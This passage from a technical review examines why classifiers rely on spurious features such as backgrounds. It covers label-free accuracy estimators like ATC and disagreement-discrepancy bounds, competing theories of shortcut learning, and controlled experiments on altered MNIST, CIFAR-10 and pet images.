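√( ln(8/δ) / (n·(1 − p)) )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided n ≥ 2·ln(4/δ)/(1 − p)². (If the weight on the background is negative, p replaces 1 − p in the bound.) For p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, n must be at least 877, and at that size the bound is 24 percentage points. It falls to 7.1 points for 10,000 examples, and it takes about half a million examples to reach 1 point.

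The proof adds two sampling errors but counts only one, so these figures should be twice as large. The bound is pessimistic, however. For the running classifier and a target with p' = 0, the standard error of the ATC estimate is about 5.8 points with 1,000 source examples and 1.8 points with 10,000. With 1,000 examples whose groups are known, the standard error was 4.7 points, so lacking group labels reduces precision only slightly in this case. At other mixes the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1 − p'.

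### Rival estimators

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with four other ways of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data:

- *Average confidence* takes the mean confidence on the target as the estimated accuracy. This is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the target, which means, for instance, that it is right on 90% of the examples to which it gives a confidence of 90%.
- *Difference of confidences* starts from the measured source accuracy and adds the change in mean confidence from source to target.
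- *Model disagreement* trains a second model on the same data with different randomness, and takes the share of target examples on which the two models disagree as the error.
- *Importance weighting* sorts source examples into bins by confidence, measures the error in each bin, and averages these errors using the share of target examples in each bin.

The table applies them to the running classifier, with unlimited data.

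| Estimate of accuracy | p' = 0.9 | p' = 0.5 | p' = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 96.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| ATC | 96.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Average confidence, weights (2, 0.8) | 83.5% | 73.9% | 61.9% |
| Average confidence, weights (20, 8) | 99.2% | 96.2% | 92.3% |
| Difference of confidences, weights (2, 0.8) | 96.7% | 87.1% | 75.1% |
| Difference of confidences, weights (20, 8) | 96.7% | 93.6% | 89.7% |
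| Disagreement with a model that has β = 0.35 | 99.4% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Importance weighting, five bins of equal size | 96.7% | 90.7% | 83.3% |

Average confidence depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves every answer unchanged but raises the average confidence on the minority group from about 62% to 92%. Gradient descent keeps increasing the weights long after the boundary has almost stopped moving, so the average-confidence estimate depends on when training stops. Scaling the weights this way doesn't affect ATC, because its threshold rises with the confidences (to about 0.953 for the larger weights) and flags the same examples. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes ATC as less sensitive than average confidence to errors in the confidence scale.

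Multiplying the running classifier's weights by about 2.83 makes its average confidence match its accuracy on the source. The estimate is still too high on other mixes, at 87.8% for p' = 0.5 and 76.7% for p' = 0. A single scale cannot make the classifier both less confident on the minority group and more confident on the majority.

Difference of confidences is correct on the source by construction, but it is correct on the target only if accuracy falls by as much as mean confidence does. For the classifier in the running example, accuracy is 33.3 points lower on the minority group than on the majority, while mean confidence is 24 points lower. With the larger weights, the gap in confidence shrinks to 7.7 points.

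Model disagreement fails because the two models make nearly the same errors. Two linear classifiers trained on the same data learn similar values of β, and they disagree only on minority examples whose distances fall between those values. Both can therefore misclassify a third of the minority group while rarely disagreeing. Garg and colleagues attribute the failure of this method and of both confidence methods to poor calibration.

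Importance weighting can give the exact answer here. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most such methods assume that the probability of a label given the input does not change. Importance weighting makes this assumption too, and it is true in the toy model. But the estimate can be wrong if a bin contains both misclassified minority examples and correctly classified majority examples, because the bin's error rate then changes with p'. With five bins of equal size, the least confident bin contains the whole minority group and an equal number of majority examples, so the method estimates the minority error at half its true value.

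In a simulation by Garg and colleagues, 100 bins with equal numbers of examples gave poor estimates, while more than five bins of equal width recovered the true accuracy. For the classifier in the running example, 100 bins with equal numbers of examples would also be exact with unlimited data, so the poor result must depend on details of the simulation, such as its classifier or sample size.

### When the groups themselves change

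The difference between the true error and the ATC estimate is always

(share of examples that are wrong but above the threshold) − (share that are right but below it).

Setting the threshold on the source makes these two shares equal there, and the estimate is correct on a target exactly when they are equal on the target too. For the running classifier, the shares correspond to the minority examples from 0.1 to 0.25 and from 0.4 to 0.55. Changing p' scales both shares by the same factor, but a change within the minority group can affect one more than the other.

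Garg and colleagues state that ATC overestimates accuracy when the largest distance in the target is below c. The table shows how changing the range of distances in the target affects the running classifier.

| Minority distances in the target | True minority error | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 (as in the source) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
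| 0.1 to 0.4 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Cutting the range at 0.7 causes no bias, because it removes only correctly classified examples above the threshold. In the dusty country with p' = 0.6, ATC therefore gives the correct accuracy of 80%, while the calculation from the source's group accuracies gave 86.7%. The bias begins when the limit falls below 0.55, or (3β − γ)/2 in general. For a classifier with β between 0.7 and 1, the flagged examples extend to c, so any limit below c causes the overestimate that the paper describes.

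The worst case in the table is a target whose animals are all very unclear. The model then misclassifies every minority example but scores each one above the threshold, so ATC predicts no errors. If the target lacks the least clear animals, ATC underestimates accuracy.

A change in the background feature also biases ATC's estimate. If the backgrounds in the target were twice as vivid, the minority error would rise to 77.8%, but ATC would still estimate 33.3%. The interval of examples that ATC flags would move from around 0.4 to around 0.8 but keep the same width.

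ATC can also fail when only the mix of groups changes, if the invariant feature is not fully predictive. For example, the earlier classifier uses the background for the fifth of the animals that are hidden. If it ignores the background whenever the animal is visible, its confidences have the same distribution at every p'. ATC therefore predicts the source accuracy of 98% for every target, but the true accuracy at p' = 0.3 is 86%. The probability of "cow" for a hidden animal on a grass background depends on p', so the condition that exempted the toy model from the impossibility result no longer holds.

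Confident errors may also be a problem in practice. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) find that ATC and most competing methods rank models poorly on the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA, and suggest that overconfidence in some subpopulations is one reason.

### Later estimators and bounds

*Confidence optimal transport*, a method from *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023), corrects average confidence by requiring the predicted labels to match the label frequencies in the source. It estimates the error as the smallest average change that would turn the target's predicted probabilities into definite labels with those frequencies. This estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence. The two methods give the same estimate in the two-feature model because the running classifier labels exactly half of the pictures "cow" at every p',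 so the frequencies already match.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim to put an upper limit on the error instead of estimating it. They point out that anyone who relies on a method such as ATC implicitly assumes that the unknown conditions behind its past success will hold for the next shift. Their method replaces those unknown conditions with one explicit condition.

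It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the share of target examples on which the two disagree minus the same share in the source. If the critic were the true labelling rule, the discrepancy would be exactly the increase in error from source to target. The condition is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. With n_S source and n_T target examples, the target error is then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no larger than

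source error + discrepancy + √( (n_S + 4n_T)·ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T) ).

For 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 percentage points.

In the toy model, the condition holds for the best linear critic because the true rule is linear. For the running classifier, that critic uses only the background, so it agrees with the classifier on every majority example and disagrees on two thirds of the minority group. At p' = 0.5, the discrepancy is 26.7 points. Without the sampling term, this gives an upper limit of 30% on the error, compared with a true error of 16.7%. The limit is valid but loose because it also covers the case where the background determines the label and the source's minority examples are the exceptions.

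Rosenfeld and Garg tighten the limit by giving the critic only the original classifier's output scores, which lowers it from 30% to 21.1% in the running example. Restricting the critic further could make the condition fail. They also expect the condition to fail more often for networks trained to make source and target indistinguishable, because such training removes the differences the critic would use. Across their benchmarks, excluding these networks, the version based on output scores gave a valid limit in 99% of cases, while ATC's error estimate was at least as high as the true error in only 30%.

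The guarantee also depends on finding a good critic. Disagreement is hard to maximize directly, so in practice researchers train the critic on a smoother substitute loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that an unsuitable substitute can underestimate the discrepancy, which makes the bound look tighter when it may be invalid. In the running example at p' = 0.5, the bound without its sampling term would fall below the true error for any critic with a discrepancy below 13.3 points.

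## Theory: toy models with other assumptions

The two skews explain how a classifier can learn to rely on the background even when the task is easy to learn. Real tasks may be harder, and some theories drop one of the five constraints. Others attribute this reliance to the size of the model, the kind of feature a network learns first, or the loss.

### A noisy invariant feature

If the animal alone does not settle the label, the background carries useful information, and the most accurate classifier for the source has to use it. Nagarajan and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian features. In every domain, x_inv follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ_inv. In the source, x_sp follows one with mean y and standard deviation σ_sp. The best classifier for the source divides each feature by its variance and answers with the sign of

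x_inv/σ_inv² + x_sp/σ_sp².

The paper prints standard deviations where the variances should be. With σ_inv = 1 and σ_sp = 2, the best classifier gives the background a quarter of the weight it gives the animal. Using the background raises source accuracy from 84.1% to 86.8%, but accuracy drops to 74.9% if the background's mean changes to −y in the target. As σ_inv shrinks towards zero, the best classifier stops using the background.

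The same reasoning applies to a background that is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability p. If σ is the standard deviation of x_inv, the best classifier has

β = (σ²/2)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

For σ = 1 and p = 0.9, β is 1.10. The classifier correctly classifies 98.2% of the majority group and 46.1% of the minority group, for a source accuracy of 93.0%. A classifier that ignores the background is 84.1% accurate on both groups and has higher overall accuracy only when p' is below about 73%. With σ = 0.5 and the same p, β falls to 0.27.

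Under the exponential loss, the spurious weight in this model is ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), the same value it approaches in the four-point dataset. But the weight on the animal stops growing at 1/σ², because the classes overlap and larger weights would increase the loss on misclassified examples by more than they reduce it on the rest. Training longer or adding more data with the same p doesn't reduce the reliance on the spurious feature.

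As Nagarajan and colleagues point out, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) and the paper that introduced the cow and camel example both attributed ERM's failure to noisy invariant features. Puli and colleagues argue that this explanation does not fit Waterbirds or CelebA, because the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds and hair color determines it in CelebA. Waterbirds may contain labelling errors, which would weaken that argument.

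### Moving, numerous and mixed features

A classifier can also fail without using the background. In another example by Nagarajan and colleagues, the true rule is "cow if x_inv is at least −0.5", but every training example has x_inv = 2y or 3y, so the max-margin boundary lies at 0. If the target contains only borderline animals, with x_inv = −0.5 + 0.1y, every cow lies at −0.4 and the classifier labels it a camel. This failure does not depend on the share p, and more data from the same source would not prevent it.

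With many weak shortcuts, the minority group can effectively disappear. Suppose there are D spurious features, each equal to y with a probability somewhat above one half, and a single invariant feature equal to y. A single shortcut often fails, but with enough of them their sum has the right sign for every training example. The max-margin classifier then uses the shortcuts to widen its margin. If each is right with a probability above ½ + c/2, Nagarajan and colleagues obtain

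‖w_sp‖ / w_inv ≥ c√D / 2

with a probability of at least 1 − δ over training sets of m examples. Their proof needs D ≥ (8/c²)·ln(m/δ), although the paper prints a much weaker condition. For shortcuts that are right just over 60% of the time, 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the printed condition asks for only 12 shortcuts. A majority vote among so few would be wrong on roughly a quarter of the examples, so they could not separate the training data. The corrected condition asks for about 2,000.

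With 2,000 such shortcuts, the combined norm of the spurious weights is at least 4.5 times the weight on the animal. If the shortcuts become random in the target data, accuracy falls to about 59% or less, even though a classifier that used only the animal would reach 100%. More training data helps very little, because the required number of shortcuts grows only with the logarithm of m.

In the last example, the inputs mix the two features. The input is (x_inv, x_inv + x_sp), with x_inv = y and x_sp = ±0.5. The second coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so the max-margin classifier uses both coordinates, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Its score is 1.2·x_inv + 0.4·x_sp, whatever the value of p. This gives β ≈ 0.17, which is too small for a change in the mix of groups to cause errors. The classifier fails only if the background feature grows to more than six times its training size,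 as it might if a camera fault brightened part of the picture.

### Dependence between animal and background

Nagarajan and colleagues break the constraint on independence with data in which x_inv + x_sp equals 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. If the background is ±0.8, x_inv is 0.2 for cows on grass and 1.8 for cows on sand, and −0.2 for camels on sand and −1.8 for camels on grass. Separating the classes with a margin of 1 takes a weight of 5 if the classifier uses only the animal, but the weights (1, 1) achieve the same margin with a norm of only 1.41. These are the max-margin classifier's weights, so β = 0.8.

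Suppose the target contains the same animals, placed at random. A cow with x_inv = 0.2 on sand scores −0.6, so the classifier labels it a camel. If p is 0.9, nine in ten cows have x_inv = 0.2, so the minority error is 90%. Balancing the groups in the source does not remove the reliance on background. At p = 0.5, β is still 0.8 and the minority error is 50%. The cause resembles the geometric skew but does not come from a small sample, so the error persists with unlimited data.

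Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study dependence in linear regression, where the target is a number. The target y and the spurious feature s are both exact linear functions of the core features z (their term for invariant features). Although s adds no information to z, they show that removing it can make predictions worse when there are fewer training examples than features.

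Their simplest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, a target y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example is z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Regression returns the weights with the smallest norm among all those that fit this example. Without s, these are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, with a norm of 2. With s, they are 1 on z₁, 0 on z₂ and 1 on s, with a norm of 1.41. The model with s therefore predicts z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂. The true coefficient of z₂ is 2, and the model without s uses 0, so including s improves predictions when α is between 0 and 4 and worsens them outside that range.

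In general, let θ and v be the vectors of coefficients that produce y and s from z, and let Π be the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover. The weight on the spurious feature is

w = θᵀΠv / (1 + vᵀΠv).

The shortcut gets a large weight when θ and v agree in the directions covered by the training data. Whether the shortcut helps depends on whether θ and v also agree in the remaining directions, and on how much the target data vary there. Khani and Liang prove that no condition on s and y alone can determine whether it helps. Collecting a balanced dataset is therefore not enough in their model. Removing one of several shortcuts can also raise the weight on another, from 2/3 to 1 in one of their examples.

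A test of the theory used pairs of handwritten digits in which both digits had the same label 90% of the time. A small network had to name the first digit after training on 1,000 labelled pairs. One version also received the second digit's label as an input.

| Pairs | Accuracy with the second label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Same labels (90%) | 96.6% | 94.8% |
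| Different labels (10%) | 53.4% | 64.1% |

The differences shrank with more training data, as the theory predicts. But in the linear model, smaller errors do not imply less reliance on s. Once the training examples cover every direction, both versions predict perfectly as long as s keeps its relation to z. The formula still gives s a weight of 4/3 for θ = (2, 2) and v = (1, 1), so the version that uses s will make errors again if that relation changes.

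### Large models that memorize the minority

Larger models usually have better average accuracy, but in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger models can do worse on the minority. A model is overparameterized if it is much larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. The researchers trained their models with reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight so that every group counts equally.

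Their simulation used 3,000 examples with p = 0.9. Each example had 100 core features with mean y and variance 100, and 100 spurious features with variance 1, whose mean was +1 or −1 depending on the background. They varied model size by passing these inputs through different numbers of random features. Worst-group error was lowest, at 28.5%, for a model too small to fit the training set. It levelled off at around 55% for very large models, although their average error was lower.

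Larger models did worse than small ones only when the majority share was high and the spurious features were sufficiently informative compared with the core features. They no longer did worse when the spurious features carried no information, and they did better when the groups were equal in size.

Memorization explains this pattern. In the simulation, the average of the core features has a standard deviation of 1, so the best classifier that uses only these features gets 15.9% of the examples wrong. To fit the training set, it would have to memorize about 480 of them. A classifier that uses the background has to memorize only the 300 minority examples. By this rough count, which ignores examples that are correct by a small margin, using the background requires less memorization as long as the minority share is below about 16%. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions, and reweighting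 increases the penalty for errors on the minority, so the model has to use the core features.

Sagawa and colleagues make this argument precise for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. As in the four-point dataset with added noise, the classifier can use the noise to correct individual training examples. A classifier that uses the spurious feature needs a squared norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority examples. One that uses the core feature needs at least a multiple of the total number of examples, because the core feature is too noisy to fit a fixed fraction of them. The max-margin classifier therefore relies on the spurious feature if the minority is small enough.

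Under the theorem's conditions, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 once N is large enough. Without noise features, a reweighted model has a worst-group error below 1/4 in the limit of unlimited data. The theorem requires a majority share of at least 2000/2001 and at least 100 minority examples, which together imply at least 200,000 majority examples. The simulation shows the effect at p = 0.9, so these conditions are far from necessary.

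Reweighting fails in large models because they can fit all the data, and multiplying an example's loss does not change the max-margin classifier. Subsampling, which discards majority examples until all groups have the same size, does change it, because a classifier based on the core features then has fewer examples to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted network, a very small one trained on all the images, had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The two networks had almost the same average error.

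### Simple features first

A different explanation is that networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary it needs. Their simplest feature has the same distribution as x_inv in the running example, so one threshold separates the classes. In their more complex features, the classes alternate in bands, so a feature with five bands needs four thresholds.

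In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one simple feature and 49 five-band features, each of which determined the label perfectly. Shuffling a feature's values among the examples tested whether the networks used it. When the simple feature was shuffled, the networks ranked examples by class no better than chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. The five-band features were not too hard to learn, because networks trained without the simple feature learned them and reached 100% accuracy.

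The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In one experiment, the simple feature predicted 95% of the labels, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, predicted all of them. Networks with one or two hidden layers and widths of 100 to 300 had test accuracies of 94% to 95% and still did not use the complex features. A search over step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. The networks' training accuracy was 98% or more, so they must have fitted many of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong, but in ways that did not carry over to new data.

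Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data contain a simple feature, a three-band feature and d − 2 noise features. After a constant number of gradient steps, the weights on the simple feature are about √d times as large as those on the three-band feature, apart from logarithmic factors. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) sought a rigorous general definition of simplicity bias for such networks, because the earlier work had demonstrated it on partly artificial datasets.

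This theory can explain reliance on backgrounds only if backgrounds are simpler than animals in the relevant sense, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. This hypothesis is plausible for green and beige landscapes, but it cannot explain the results for linear tasks, in which one threshold on the animal is enough. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. The later analysis of the XOR task partly answers this objection, because in that task a linear shortcut eventually suppresses the non-linear true rule.

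*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can do worse on one group because that group is more complex for the model, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

### Large margins or equal margins

Max-margin theories and simplicity bias explain the role of the margin in opposite ways. In the data of Shah and colleagues, a classifier that combined all the features would have a much larger margin than one that used only the simple feature, and the networks fail because they do not find the larger-margin classifier. Puli and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the preference for large margins. Their example has fewer features than training examples, so the failure does not require overparameterization.

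They propose aiming for equal margins. A classifier with a large minimum margin can still give majority examples much higher scores than minority examples, which is a sign that it uses the shortcut. In the four-point dataset with added noise, suppose there are more examples than features and every example must have the same score b on the correct side. This gives more equations than weights. Putting a weight of b on the invariant feature alone solves all of them, and with probability 1 the noise rules out any other solution.

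One of their losses multiplies each score by 1 − σ(score/T), where σ is the sigmoid function and T is a constant, and then applies the logistic loss. The product is largest when the score is about 1.28T, so raising a score further does not reduce the loss. The paper gives the best score as 0.278T, but that is the value of the product at its maximum. On their linear task with added noise, this loss produced nearly perfect test accuracy.

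However, the guarantee depends on every animal being equally easy to recognize. In the running example, x_inv varies between 0.1 and 1, so no linear classifier can give every example the same score. Squared loss pulls all scores towards 1 on the correct side, so minimizing it puts weight on the background to even them out. With unlimited data and p = 0.9, the weights are about 1.12 on the animal and 0.31 on the background, so β ≈ 0.27 and the minority error is 19%, while the max-margin classifier makes no errors. A non-linear model could avoid the problem by first converting every cow, clear or unclear, to the same value. The preference for equal margins therefore helps only if the model can make this conversion or the animals are already equally easy to recognize.

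### Where the predictions differ

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism accounts for every failure, even in simple tasks. Several causes may act on one dataset, but the table covers each separately. "Longer training" means training that continues after the model fits the data as well as it can.

| Cause | More minority examples | Larger model | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
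| Geometric skew | Reliance falls if new examples lie nearer the boundary; copies do nothing | No general prediction | Reliance remains |
| Statistical skew | Reliance falls, even if the new examples are copies | No general prediction | Reliance falls, but slowly under exponential or logistic loss |
| Noisy invariant feature | Reliance falls as the minority share rises, to zero at equal groups | No change once the model can represent the best source classifier | No change |
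| Many weak shortcuts | Reliance falls only if enough examples contradict the shortcuts' combined vote | Reliance can rise if the model gains access to more shortcuts | Reliance remains |
| Dependence between features | Errors fall if new examples cover missing combinations; equal groups are not enough | More features than examples leave more directions uncovered | Reliance remains |
| Overparameterization | Reliance falls; reweighting existing examples does nothing in the limit | Minority error rises if the majority is large and the shortcut informative | Reliance remains |
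| Simplicity bias | Little change while the simple feature still predicts most labels | No change at the sizes tested | No general prediction |
| Large margins with noise features | Reliance falls once memorizing the minority costs too much | Reliance can rise with more noise features | Reliance remains |

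## Controlled experiments on altered image datasets

Nagarajan and colleagues tested their theory on images to which they had added the shortcut themselves. They could choose how often the shortcut agreed with the label, then change only the shortcut in the target data. Any loss of accuracy must then come from that change. This is harder to establish for a natural background, because other things in a photograph change along with the background.

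The experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST (again split into two classes), photographs from CIFAR-10, and photographs of cats and dogs. The results are averages over at least five runs.

| Images | Source | Target | Model | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | An added number agrees with the label for a share p | It always disagrees | Max-margin on random features | Declines steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1 |
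| CIFAR-10 | Colored lines match the class in half the images | The lines no longer track the class | ResNet | Falls from 84.6% to 72.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 99.9% bluish and 0.1% greenish, regardless of class | All greenish | ResNet | Falls by at least about 20 points, to about 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Every image has a line in one color channel | The line is brighter | ResNet | Falls by at least 27 points, to about 58% |

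### Digits with an added number

In the digit experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues computed the 50,000 numbers in x_inv by multiplying each image's 784 pixel values by a matrix of random numbers and setting the negative results to zero. With this many features, a linear classifier can separate the classes in every training set they used, the largest of which had 6,400 images. The added feature is +100 or −100, and its magnitude is about a tenth of the length of x_inv.

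The correlation is fully reversed in the target, so the experiment measures accuracy on the minority group. A version with two CIFAR-10 classes gave similar results. It used only two classes because random features gave poor accuracy, even without a shift, when the ten classes were grouped into two sets of five.

The argument about geometric skew depends on rising max-margin norms, which were measured on samples of 100 to 6,400 of these images. The norm was nearly the same when the classifier also had to classify the remaining training images correctly, as the lower bound requires.

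These experiments always had many more features than images, so memorization may explain why the norms rose, as it does with the noise coordinates of Puli and colleagues. The rise therefore supports the premise of the theorem but does not show that larger samples contain harder examples.

Neural networks have no equally clear margin, so Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far training on between about 1,800 and 50,000 images moved the weights from their starting values. The distance grew with the number of images for a fully connected network on digits. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it grew when the step size was fixed but levelled off with Adam and a shrinking step size. They attribute the levelling off to the shrinking steps. Some of the runs with a fixed step size did not fit all the training images, reaching only 99% accuracy on them. The evidence for growing norms is therefore weaker for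 networks than for linear classifiers.

### Colored lines on photographs

For the second experiment, they drew a vertical line through the middle of each of the three color channels and a horizontal line through the first channel. Each line is either bright or dark, which gives 16 combinations, and they assigned ten of these to the ten classes. Half of the training images carry the combination that belongs to their class. The other half carry one of the other nine at random. (The paper gives each of the nine a tenth of the remaining probability, but the probabilities add up to one only if each gets a ninth.)

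The correlation is strong for any pair of classes, even though the lines match the class in only half of the images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so about 2,500 trucks carry the truck lines and about 278 carry the ship lines. This 9 to 1 ratio is the same as that of cows on grass to cows on sand at p = 0.9.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 84.6% to 72.5%, which is smaller than the gap between images whose lines match their class and images whose lines don't. If the lines in the target are random, a tenth of the images still match by chance. In that case, the two accuracies imply that the network classified nearly 100% of the matching images correctly and about 70% of the others. The lines don't cause all of the errors on the other images, since a ResNet trained on photographs without lines would also make mistakes.

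Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to geometric skew, because the ResNet has to move its weights further to fit more images. They base this explanation on the runs with a fixed step size. But the 9 to 1 ratio also creates statistical skew, and this experiment cannot separate its effect from that of geometric skew.

### Bluish and greenish pets

In the experiment with cats and dogs, color is uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues emptied the red channel of each photograph and filled the other two with a grayscale version of the photograph. The blue channel has 95% of the brightness and the green channel 5% in bluish images, and the shares are reversed in greenish ones. About 18 of the 18,000 training images were greenish.

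When all test images were greenish, accuracy was about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy dropped less when 10% of the training images were greenish.

They explain this result using the sum and difference of the two channels. The sum is the same picture whatever the color, so it can serve as the invariant feature. The difference, blue minus green, is a scaled copy of the picture if the image is bluish and a negative of it if the image is greenish. Weights on the difference that distinguish bluish cats from bluish dogs therefore tend to give the opposite answer for greenish ones. The output of these weights is a spurious feature that agrees with the label for most training images, even though nobody looking at the pictures would notice a correlation.

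Their argument is informal, and in a linear model it explains only part of the failure. Suppose a max-margin classifier has no offset and is trained only on bluish images. Its weights on the blue channel are then 19 times as large as those on the green channel. Changing an image from bluish to greenish shrinks its score to about a tenth but keeps the same sign, so the change causes no errors. It can cause errors only if the classifier has an offset or, like the network, is non-linear.

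Nagarajan and colleagues also observe that the minority group has to be much smaller here than with an ordinary shortcut to cause a similar loss. They attribute this to the spurious feature taking smaller values, since cats and dogs differ less along any single direction than two plain colors do. With smaller values, the lower bound on the spurious weight holds only for a smaller minority group.

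A related experiment with digits put most of each image's brightness in the first of two channels during training and all of it in the second channel at test time. Accuracy fell more than it did for control networks, which were trained either on images with brightness split evenly between the channels or on a mixture of images that favored the first channel and images that favored the second. In one version, the second channel was empty during training. Gradient descent then never changes the weights on that channel, so skew isn't needed to explain why that version failed.

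### Changes outside the subpopulation model

The experiment with the brighter line breaks the constraint that the features are not mixed together. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to the third color channel of every CIFAR-10 image, so the line carries no information about the label. They compressed the channel's range to a ninth of its original size to make room for very bright and very dark lines, which left a faint copy of the photograph in that channel.

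Nagarajan and colleagues compare the brighter line in the target images to a camera glitch. They report 57.6% accuracy on these images, apparently with a spread of 19.5 points across runs. If so, some networks failed much more severely than others.

A control experiment supports their explanation. They removed the photograph from the third channel and left only the line, and a change in brightness then had no effect on accuracy. The network thus seems to be vulnerable to the line because it uses the third channel to recognize the object, even though the copy there is faint. Two further results fit this account:

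- When half of the training images had a horizontal line instead of a vertical one, the network became more robust to changes in brightness.
- Gaussian noise did not cause the failure. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that random changes do not line up with the learned weights, whereas a line is more likely to.

The brightness of the line changes in every group, so this is not a subpopulation shift.

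Another experiment with digits replaces the single shortcut with many weak ones. Each image has a second channel in which every pixel is either off or faintly lit. A pixel is lit with probability p in one class and 1 − p in the other, independently of the other pixels. A model trained on images with p = 0.55 and images with p = 0.60 dropped to zero accuracy on test images with p = 0.

A single pixel carries little information at p = 0.55, but a majority vote among 784 pixels is right for about 99.7% of the images. The training data therefore contain almost no minority group of images for which the vote is wrong. The test at p = 0 is also harsher than reversing the correlation, which would set p to 0.45 or 0.40. Every pixel now indicates the wrong class, so the combined signal is ten times as strong as it is on average at p = 0.55, and even a classifier that relied mainly on the digit could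 fail.

### Duplicating the majority group

Most of these datasets have both skews, so they cannot show how much each contributes. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical skew by comparing two training sets:

1. The control set contains every image both with a shortcut that agrees with the label and with one that disagrees.
2. The duplicated set contains the same images, plus extra copies of those on which the shortcut agrees, until these outnumber the others by about 10 to 1.

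The control set has no geometric skew. Suppose a linear classifier with a nonzero weight w_sp on the shortcut gives every example in a two-class control set a score of at least 1. Because each image occurs with both values of the shortcut, the same classifier with weight −w_sp does too. The average of the two classifiers also gives every example a score of at least 1, but it ignores the shortcut and has a smaller norm. The max-margin classifier therefore has w_sp = 0. Extra copies add no new points, so they don't change this solution, and any additional reliance on the shortcut must come from the group frequencies.

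| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | A second channel that is entirely on or off | Ten combinations of colored lines |
| Model | Fully connected network | ResNet |
| Distinct images | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Control set | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Duplicated set | 330,000 | 455,000 |
| Agreeing to disagreeing, control set | 1 : 1 | 1 : 9 |
| Agreeing to disagreeing, duplicated set | 10 : 1 | 9.1 : 1 |

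In CIFAR-10, the control set contains each photograph with all ten combinations of lines, only one of which belongs to its class. After duplication, images with the right lines outnumber those with any particular wrong combination by 82 to 1. The correlation between two classes is therefore much stronger than in the digit experiment, although the overall ratio is slightly lower. (The paper gives the overall ratio as 10 to 1, but its set sizes imply about 9.1 to 1.)

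Nagarajan and colleagues then tested the networks on the majority and minority groups separately, while also varying the strength of the shortcut. On both tasks, the network trained on the duplicated set was less robust. (One sentence in their appendix has the CIFAR-10 result the other way round, but it attributes the result to the statistical skew, so this looks like a slip.)

The result is good evidence that frequency alone can increase a network's reliance on a shortcut. The size of the effect may depend on the length of training. If all the networks trained for the same number of epochs, those trained on the duplicated digits took 5.5 times as many gradient steps as their controls, and those trained on the duplicated photographs took 9.1 times as many. In the linear theory, longer training reduces the reliance, so the extra steps should have made the effect smaller.

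The design does not show that the reliance is left over from unfinished training. If the network cannot fit every example, extra copies also change which classifier has the lowest average loss. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training for longer to see whether the reliance fades.

The control network for CIFAR-10 was not completely robust either, although its training set had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn. The network was trained on only 5,000 distinct photographs, and its overall accuracy was also low.

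### A test on survey data

The same paper gives exact figures for a dataset without images, which describes 1,892 people by 20 features such as height, weight and habits. The task is to separate lower from higher levels of obesity, and the chosen shortcut is whether a person mainly uses public transport. In the original data, this agrees with the label about 47% of the time, so it is almost uninformative. A max-margin classifier gave it a weight of only 0.008 times the norm of all the weights and classified every test example correctly.

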